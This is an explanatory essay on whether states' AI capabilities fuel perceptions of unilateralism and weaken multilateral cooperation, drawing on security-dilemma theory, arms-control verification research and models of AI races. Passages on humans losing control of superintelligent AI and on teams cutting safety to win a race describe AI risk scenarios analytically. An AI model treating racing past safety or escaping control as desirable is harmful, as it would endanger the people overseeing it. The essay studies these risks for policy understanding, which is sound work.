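# How AI capabilities can fuel perceptions of unilateralism and weaken multilateral cooperation among states

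## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) by funding research, buying AI systems for their armed forces and restricting exports of the chips that run them. They also meet at the United Nations (UN), at summits and in smaller groups to discuss common rules. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected the competition to hinder efforts to agree on rules, because major powers and leading companies all want to benefit from AI before their rivals do.

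A more specific claim has four steps:

1. A state comes to value AI as a strategic asset, perhaps even as the source of a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals.
2. It therefore prefers a free hand to common rules.
3. Other states see unilateralism, that is, they come to believe the state means to go its own way.
4. Cooperation through shared institutions weakens.

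The claim could hold for any state with a strong AI industry, though most of the argument concerns the United States and China. Whether AI capabilities fuel perceptions of unilateralism and whether those perceptions weaken multilateral cooperation are separate steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A state values AI as a strategic asset | Strategies, budgets and export controls that treat a lead in AI as a matter of national power | Officials treat AI like any other industry |
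| 2. It prefers a free hand | It refuses or waters down rules on AI, gives its lead or the race as the reason, and still accepts rules in other fields | It refuses rules in every field alike, or asks for rules on AI because it is ahead |
| 3. Others see unilateralism | Other governments describe it as going its own way on AI | They put the refusal down to a quarrel over wording, or hardly react |
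| 4. Cooperation weakens | States then leave talks, settle for weaker texts or move to closed groups, and point to the first state's conduct | Membership and texts hold up, or the others go ahead without it |

Even where all four steps occur, one need not have caused the next. A government that prizes AI can reject a treaty for an unrelated reason, such as disliking the drafting. The logic of the second step is also open to question, because a state that leads in AI might want rules that hold its rivals back. And sometimes the opposite of the fourth step has happened. In a chapter of Malone and Khong's *Unilateralism and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2003), Georg Nolte described how the United States refused to compromise in the talks that set up the International Criminal Court. The American stance helped persuade France and Russia to support the court despite their own reservations.

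### Why AI counts as a strategic asset

The same AI has civilian and military uses. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classifies AI as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses and lasting effects across economies, like electricity or the steam engine. The chips and models that help a company write software can also help an army sort satellite images or find flaws in an enemy's network. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, reject the phrase "arms race" because most of what states pursue in AI is not military, and because weapons, once built, do not make an economy more productive. They describe a contest in which the winner takes most of the gains and success depends on data, hardware, software and skilled people.

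The United States and China have the greatest AI capabilities. Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%. Private investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* (2026) warns that the Chinese figure leaves out large state funds. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead and had about seven times China's computing capacity. He adds that their higher revenue and greater computing power attract engineers from abroad, many of them Chinese. But the number of AI researchers and developers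 moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The American lead is small enough that officials in both countries can plausibly believe it might change hands.

### Multilateral, bilateral, minilateral, unilateral

The political scientist Robert Keohane defined multilateralism in 1990 as "the practice of co-ordinating national policies in groups of three or more states". In *Multilateralism* (1992), John Ruggie objected that this definition would include arrangements nobody thinks of as multilateral. His main example was the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht devised for Nazi Germany from 1934. Germany made a separate deal with each partner on the goods, quantities and prices. It often bought more than it sold, then required the partner to spend the balance on overpriced German goods. The scheme covered many countries and could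 have covered the globe, but each deal was different and Germany was a party to every one.

Ruggie considers the kind of rule more important to multilateral cooperation than the number of states. Such cooperation rests on "generalized" principles of conduct, which set out what is proper for a whole class of actions regardless of the parties' interests in a given case. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, two countries could negotiate a tariff cut between themselves but then had to extend it to all the other members. Collective security also follows a general rule. In an ordinary alliance, state A promises to help B if C attacks, while in a collective security system A also promises to help C if B attacks.

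According to Ruggie, members therefore treat the matter as indivisible, so that an attack on one concerns them all. They also expect benefits to roughly even out over time, whereas parties to a bilateral bargain want each favour repaid at once. Together, the two definitions make multilateralism cooperation among three or more states under rules that apply to all of them alike. A ban on some kind of autonomous weapon (a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action) would be multilateral if it bound every party equally. If one government supplied AI chips to thirty countries on different terms for each, those would be bilateral deals.

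Ruggie called this a highly demanding form of cooperation and expected it to be less common than the alternatives. Figures on military force and sanctions are consistent with that. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Unilateralism in Foreign Policy*, an encyclopedia article, cites a count of 212 occasions on which American presidents used military force between 1948 and 1998, only 45 of them in a multilateral setting. About a third of 1,024 cases of economic sanctions were multilateral. States often act alone, so a single refusal to cooperate on AI is weak evidence that AI has changed anything.

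Malone and Khong define unilateralism as a tendency to opt out of a multilateral framework, "whether existing or proposed", or to tackle an international problem alone when collective action is available. In short, it means acting alone, or refusing common rules, on a matter that affects other states. Malone and Khong warn against separating unilateralism too sharply from multilateralism, since many policies mix the two. Nico Krisch, a contributor to their volume, found that the United States often led the negotiation of treaties and then declined to ratify them.

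Minilateralism is cooperation within a small, chosen group of states instead of an open institution. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992, and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it in *Minilateralism* (2009). Naím wanted governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and bring together the smallest number that could make a real difference to a given problem, which he put at about 20 for trade or climate. He conceded that those left out would call this undemocratic, and proposed letting any country join later if it accepted the rules. But in *The New “New Multilateralism”* (2015), Patrick granted that small groups are fast and flexible but saw little evidence yet that they get better results. He also worried that governments would choose whichever forum suited them while the formal bodies decayed.

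Some AI groupings already raise this worry. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, and it had 24 signatories by June 2026. In July 2026, China and 28 other founding members set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither group is tiny, but Pax Silica is minilateral because it is a coalition of American partners. According to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), the US government has reportedly warned countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement that they cannot belong to both camps. That condition is very different from the open membership Naím proposed.

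### Where states discuss AI

Most of the evidence on the four steps comes from a handful of forums.

- In the UN General Assembly every member state has one vote, and its resolutions on AI are recommendations.
- The First Committee is the Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, where states vote on resolutions before the full Assembly does.
- Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text.
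- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together experts who assess the evidence for governments.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a UN meeting open to all member states, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027.
- The AI summits began in the United Kingdom in 2023 and moved on to South Korea, France and India.
- The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) deal with how armed forces use AI.

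The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Global Dialogue owes its legitimacy to including everyone, which also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a modest start, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as groups of states aiming for shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by 2027. Chatham House thinks Britain could rally support for this because it has signed Pax Silica and still talks to both the United States and China. A state can therefore join a small group without giving up on universal forums.

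### Conduct, intention and perception

Conduct is what a state does, and outsiders can often see it. Intention is what its government wants, which outsiders have to infer from what officials say and how they behave on other subjects. Perceived unilateralism is other states' belief that a state means to act alone, whether or not it does. Three cases show how much conduct, intention and perception can differ.

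If a state builds data centres and trains powerful models on its own soil without breaking or rejecting any common rule, it is not engaging in unilateralism. States routinely develop their industries without asking one another. Other governments may still call it unilateral, because they cannot be sure what the models are for and will be affected by the results.

Some domestic acts do count as unilateral. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how a US export-control directive of June 2026 required the company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. The directive was unilateral, whatever its motive, because one government decided alone on something that people in many countries were using.

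A state that declines to sign a new text is harder to judge. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States rejoined the agency in July 2023 but, as Klein and Patrick noted in March 2024, had not adopted the recommendation. Malone and Khong's definition of unilateralism covers opting out of proposed frameworks as well as existing ones, so it would include staying out of such a text. Applied strictly, though, the definition would make any government that votes no unilateralist, even one that finds the text too weak or prefers to negotiate elsewhere. What the government does next is a better guide. It may offer amendments or accept similar duties in another forum, or it may want no rule at all. This distinction matters when interpreting the change in the US vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025.

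Leaving a treaty is the clearest case of unilateral action. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Such a withdrawal is unilateral even when it is lawful, because one party decides alone to end a rule that another relied on. The treaty was bilateral, between Washington and Moscow, so the withdrawal did not end a multilateral rule in Ruggie's sense. The US government wanted to build a missile defence and may have intended nothing broader, but the withdrawal was seen as part of a wider pattern. Malone and Khong quote a British newspaper report that grouped it with the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and of the International Criminal Court, as instances of a country "going it alone".

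### Rival explanations

Those quarrels of 2001 had nothing to do with AI, and a refusal of AI rules today may have little to do with it either. The government refusing may instead have turned against international bodies in general. Magyarics (2026), in *Multilateralizmus, ha kell, de unilateralizmus, ha lehet* ("multilateralism if necessary, but unilateralism if possible"), argues that American policy has always had both tendencies, and that the country took up multilateral commitments in the late 1940s only because it could not otherwise defend its interests against the communist powers. Ikenberry, in *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?*, asked in the early 2000s how deep a new unilateral turn went, and thought it was not inevitable. Patrick found that George W. Bush and Barack Obama, despite their differences in tone, both favoured small groups that left the United States free to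 act. When a government walks out of climate, health and AI talks in the same year, its view of AI explains very little, so a government that refuses only on AI and stays in the other talks is much better evidence for the claim.

Rivalry between the United States and China could also fuel perceptions of unilateralism and weaken cooperation without AI. Klein and Patrick point to increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, where the dispute was over control of the internet. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* traces Pax Silica's predecessors, earlier American efforts to build coalitions on technology and minerals, back to 2018. On this view, AI is the two powers' latest disagreement. One could test this by checking whether their positions hardened as AI improved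 or were already just as hard.

Pressure from the AI industry could also explain why a government resists multilateral rules. Companies have reason to fight rules on their products whether or not any official believes in a strategic advantage, and firms in other sectors have done so successfully. The encyclopedia article on the three "-isms" cites the political scientist David Skidmore on how American interest groups push their government away from multilateral agreements, and gives oil and gas companies' opposition to the Kyoto Protocol as an example. If industry pressure were the main cause, we would expect a government to resist rules on commercial models more than limits on weapons, where most AI companies have less to lose. But a company lobbying against regulation can tell officials that it would give China the lead. If officials believe this, industry pressure has produced the first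 step of the claim, and the two explanations become very hard to separate.

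## Why one state's AI progress can alarm others: the security dilemma

A government may build up its AI purely for its own safety and still frighten its neighbours. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz described it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He wrote that groups living side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack and domination, so they acquire power to protect themselves. Other groups then feel less secure and "prepare for the worst". Because nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues even if no group is greedy or foolish.

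Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when states can escape the dilemma. He pointed out that people can usually protect themselves without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid foreign coasts and cut other countries off from their colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks the British were partly right about the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany. A state that trains a powerful model to find flaws in its own computer networks is in a similar position, because the same model can find flaws in other states' networks.

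Jervis also explains how a frightened state can look aggressive. A government knows its own motives are defensive and assumes that others know it too. When a rival objects, the government concludes that the rival must be planning aggression, since an innocent state would have nothing to fear. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, reasoned this way in 1949 when a senator asked him about the NATO treaty. He replied that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

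A government that thinks like this about AI will see little reason to explain its programme or accept limits on it. Other states may then decide that it intends to act alone, which would be the third step of the claim. But a state can fear its neighbour's AI and still expect the neighbour to sign a treaty. The security dilemma explains the fear. Whether that fear turns into a belief that the neighbour is acting unilaterally depends on what the neighbour does next.

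### Attack, defence and where AI falls

According to Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He splits this into a question about money (does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack?) and a question about timing (does a state do better to strike first or to wait?). The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A country that relies on forts and fixed guns cannot invade anybody, and its neighbours can see that. The two variables give four combinations:

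- **Attack has the advantage, and offence and defence look alike.** Jervis calls this world "doubly dangerous". States that are content with what they have buy the same weapons as aggressors, and in a crisis everyone has a reason to strike first.
- **Defence has the advantage, but the two look alike.** The dilemma persists in a milder form, because new arms add more to a state's own safety than they take from its rivals'. Jervis thinks most of history resembles this.
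- **Attack has the advantage, but states can tell the two apart.** A peaceful state can arm without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. Aggression may still pay, so states have to watch one another closely.
- **Defence has the advantage, and states can tell the two apart.** Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them.

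Jervis's second variable is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, and with AI this is difficult. Software that sorts satellite images to warn of an invasion can also pick targets for one. An outsider who knew how many chips a country has, or even had a copy of its best model, would still not know what its army plans to do with them. Describing a system as defensive does not rule out its use in an attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which seem obviously defensive, to cover the battlefield.

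Experts disagree on the first variable, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews their arguments. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping them invent biological weapons. Others worry that it could locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on for retaliation, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Such a defence could threaten other states because, as Jervis observed, a state that could shield its own cities would be free to threaten everyone else's. The political scientist James Fearon argues, however, that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if the AI were far more capable than people. Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues consider the effects very hard to predict, and warn that even unjustified worries about a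 first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

Jervis made much the same point about 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European leaders that attacking worked, so they planned for a short war that the first to move would win. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Had the leaders known this, Jervis wrote, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. AI probably belongs somewhere between his first two worlds, and officials' beliefs determine which one states act as if they live in. Officials have little firm evidence to correct those beliefs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

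A belief that attack has the advantage over defence also affects how states form alliances. If leaders expect wars to be short, they look for allies in peacetime because they would not have time once fighting started. Jervis expected the world to drift towards two camps as a result, with more tension between them. The rivalry between Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization partly resembles this pattern, but it is weak evidence because a wish for secure supplies of minerals and chips would be enough to explain Pax Silica.

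### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis used a story from Rousseau, the Stag Hunt, to show how states can fail to cooperate even when they all want to. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit.

The payoffs in this example are invented, but they follow Rousseau's order of preferences. Two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their military AI or race. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

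Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing if *p* is at least 2/3. So two states that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back.

The threshold can also be written as *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a state loses by restraining when its rival races (2 − 0 = 2) and *G* is what it gains by restraining when its rival restrains too (4 − 3 = 1).

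| Version of the example | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A lead matters more | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | −2 | 8/9 |
| Racing alone is the best outcome | 4 | more than 4 | 2 | −2 | No value is enough |
| A lead matters more, but racing is dangerous | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | −2 | 4/9 |

In the second row, officials now think a lead in AI could be decisive, so racing alone looks better and restraining alone looks worse. Together, these changes raise the required trust to 8/9. Either change by itself would have raised it to 4/5.

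In the third row, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the two states play it only once, neither has a reason to hold back. Jervis notes that repetition can make cooperation possible, because a state that expects to face the same rival again may hold back now so that its rival will hold back later.

The last row adds a danger that earlier arms races did not have. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with people losing control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. If that danger lowers both racing payoffs by 2, the threshold falls to 4/9, and restraint is the better choice even when the rival is slightly more likely to race than not. But this version overstates the case for restraint, because AI that had escaped control would also harm the state that held back. If that state's payoff also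 falls by 2, to −4, the threshold is 8/13, or about 62%.

Officials also have to believe in the danger and weigh it against their fear of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. In the example, restraining alone would then have a very low payoff, which would push the threshold back up towards 1.

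Trust becomes harder still when many states are involved. Suppose ten other states could each spoil an agreement by racing, and each decides independently. For there to be a 2/3 chance that all ten hold back, the chance for each must be just over 96%. This supports Naím's case for small groups, at least while only a few states can build the most advanced AI.

Talk of a race can also help to start one. Jervis's hunters become less trustworthy once they voice doubts about each other, because each doubt gives the others a reason to defect first. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they fear that it may feel compelled to race if the story that it is doing so becomes widely accepted. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that almost all promotion of that story came from people and organisations linked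 to the United States.

### Showing restraint, and states that want more than safety

States can influence *p*. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) stresses that the pressure to compete varies a good deal, even though states never have a government above them. Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who has modelled the problem mathematically, both argue that a peaceful state can make its intentions known. Promises do little because an aggressor would make them too, so a state is more persuasive when it makes a sacrifice that an aggressor would be unwilling to make.

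Jervis writes that around 1960 a number of American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to put its missiles in hardened shelters, because they thought a rival that felt less vulnerable would be less dangerous. He suggested that the United States might give up some of its ability to hunt submarines, so that the Soviet Union could be sure of its power to retaliate. He also recommended breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more, and neither gains much by cheating once.

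Such signals are harder to send with AI. Several nuclear powers have given assurances about keeping humans in control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would stick to such a rule. Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance. A government could delay a powerful military model, which would be a real sacrifice, but other states could not easily tell whether it had held the model back or was hiding it. Cancelling a large data centre would be easier to see, but it would also hurt the civilian economy, so few governments are likely to offer it as a gesture.

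Signalling does not help if the other state wants more than safety, as Jervis recognised. He wrote that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and that a policy that might have suited a contented Germany "helped destroy Europe". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit the capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Even the Cold War may be a poor example of the security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise that Jervis had come to think the dilemma had not caused the Cold War.

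A greedy state belongs in the third row of the table and a frightened one in the second, but outsiders see only that both are racing. If a leading state refuses common rules because it wants to dominate, others are right to see unilateralism, and reassurance will not change their minds. If it refuses out of fear, a way to check on its rivals might persuade it to return to negotiations.

### What inspectors need to see, and what they must not

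States have seldom agreed to limit their arms, even though verification, or checking that others keep to an agreement, could in principle make motives irrelevant. A state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it, and if the rival would catch any cheating at once and respond, neither side needs to trust the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors learn about more than compliance.

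They model two states, one that might arm and one that watches it and can respond with an arms build-up or war. A deal has to meet two conditions:

1. The watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay. The required level of monitoring rises with the speed at which the other state could arm and the advantage it would gain.
2. The inspections must not teach the watching state so much that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal.

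No deal is possible if meeting the first condition takes more openness than the second allows. Sometimes spies and satellites can see enough from outside that states don't need inspections. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result is more hopeful than the third row of the table because the states in this model deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating.

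Iraq in the 1990s shows how the two conditions can clash. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, who needed to see sites that included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Other states could make the same mistake about a government that turns inspectors away from its AI laboratories.

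Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. They could not limit air forces the same way, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. A limit would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 avoided this problem. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators agreed on more limited visits and, at one missile factory, a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

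### Technologies in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies make this clash between inspection and secrecy worst, using 24 that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they compare how easily an observer can distinguish the two uses and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. States need more inspections when the uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

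| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | Warships. Deals are possible if states rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. Deals need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970. Almost no deals. |

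States accept inspectors in nuclear plants because the plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but failed. The Soviet side wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The American side said it would never use the shuttle that way but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Vaynman and Volpe call this bottom-right corner of the table the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has had major verification problems.

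AI looks like a candidate for the dead zone. Its civilian and military forms are hard to distinguish, and Natorski classes it as a general-purpose technology, the kind studied in the economics research from which Vaynman and Volpe took their measure of how far a technology has spread. The fit is uncertain, however, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons in themselves and which states have had little to gain from limiting. Technologies can also change category. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and American negotiators wanted to inspect them all. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos and were easy to distinguish from spacecraft.

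Politics can matter as much as technology. Arms control sometimes becomes possible because a change of leader or social unrest has made the future uncertain, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*.

The dead zone gives governments a reason to refuse rules on AI other than wanting to act without constraints. A state might be willing to accept a limit but vote against it because it could not tell whether its rivals were complying. We would then expect it to ask for better verification and to support rules it could check.

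### Chips, data centres and models

How well states could verify an AI agreement depends on which part of AI it covers. Chips are the easiest to verify, since they are physical objects and a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan. Governments could count them at the factory or the border without inspecting laboratories. But a count would show only how much AI a country could run, not how the country would use it. States could instead set a low limit on chips for all purposes. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea for the period between the world wars, a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military. Compliance would have been easy to check, but the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great.

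Large data centres, like battleships, are big, slow to build and difficult to hide, so a limit on their number or size might not need inspectors. A limit on what runs inside them would need inspectors, and because one building may serve banks, hospitals and an army, they could learn trade secrets, military secrets and which targets to bomb. The bombing risk is plausible, since Rendall and colleagues discuss strikes on data centres as a way for a state to stop a rival's AI programme. A device like the missile-factory sensor might help, for example one that reported only whether a data centre was training a model above an agreed size. Each side would have to be convinced that the other could neither fool the device nor spy through it.

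Models are the hardest part to verify. A model is a set of files that its owner can copy and move, and testing it thoroughly requires access to the model itself, which the owner wants to protect. Autonomous weapons, the subject of the CCW talks, are also hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human order to fire may differ only in its software from one that does not, and an army could change that software after inspectors left.

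Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether states could verify any international limit on superintelligence, and whether they would accept the monitoring this required. They also expect better algorithms to let developers build such systems on widely available hardware in the long run. If so, an agreement that relies on counting chips and data centres will gradually stop working.

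Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might even allow states to make binding commitments. The history of satellites offers some support. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, while similar talks succeeded in the early 1970s, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe instead think the main change was in the rockets, because military and civilian ones no longer looked alike. If better surveillance made the difference, AI that gets more out of satellite images and intercepted messages could make new agreements possible, but if the change in rockets did, such AI would help much less unless military AI also became easier to recognise.

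Better monitoring can alarm states too. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, notes that information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal military targets. An AI system that searches satellite images for banned missiles could find permitted ones as well, including the mobile launchers that a nuclear power counts on to survive a first strike.

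Joint research on AI safety is less demanding for governments than limits on AI. Rendall and colleagues think that such research could succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, and that it would make the first state to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. States could share this research without inspecting each other's data centres, though they would still have to decide how much to reveal about their own models.

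## What models of technology races predict

People who favour an AI race usually believe that the first state to build far superior AI would gain a decisive advantage. A government that believes this has a reason to avoid any rule that might slow it down. Some researchers doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive, while others have modelled what states would do if it were.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

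*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could rapidly improve itself. A laboratory might build an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The leading state might then reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone could catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues think its advantage could be as overwhelming as the conquistadors' was over the Aztecs.

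They describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have nothing to fear even from nuclear weapons.

Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent such a monopoly, and he explains why in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. AI would remove that protection only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

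A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation nobody could rehearse. Fearon does not see how even superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide submarines in large lakes. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers do with drugs.

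Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also quote a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon responds to this kind of argument by saying that if AI could do anything physics allows, no policy would protect anyone. Racing for such powers would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

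Nobody can test either view yet, but Fearon at least identifies the tasks AI would have to perform, and an attacker would need to be confident of succeeding at nearly all of them. However, his argument applies only to attacks on states with nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, so a lead that would not be decisive between the United States and China could still be decisive against most UN members, which have no nuclear weapons.

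A false belief could also start a race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about AI, regardless of what it can do. The first step of the claim therefore requires only that enough officials believe Hendrycks and colleagues, even if they are wrong.

### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote down a simple model of a race whose winner builds the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

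- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

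Two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 start with the same safety level *s*, and neither knows either team's capability. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.01 × *s*. But it already had a 1/2 chance of winning, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team as long as *s* is above 1/2. Both teams end up at 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

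With five teams, each has a 1/5 chance of winning, so the same cut carries an expected loss of 0.002, and a team benefits from further cuts until *s* falls to 1/5. The chance of a disaster is then 80%. In general, *s* = *µ* / (*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety.

If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is the gap between its capability and the runner-up's, divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, the runner-up can draw level only by choosing a safety level 0.3 below the leader's. When *e* is 1, the leader can choose 0.3 and win, with a 70% chance of disaster. The runner-up would have to take no precautions to draw level, and certain disaster is no better for it than losing. When *e* is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The runner-up could draw level with a safety level of 0.3, but its expected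 payoff would be 0.3, the same as if it let the leader win, so it has no reason to try.

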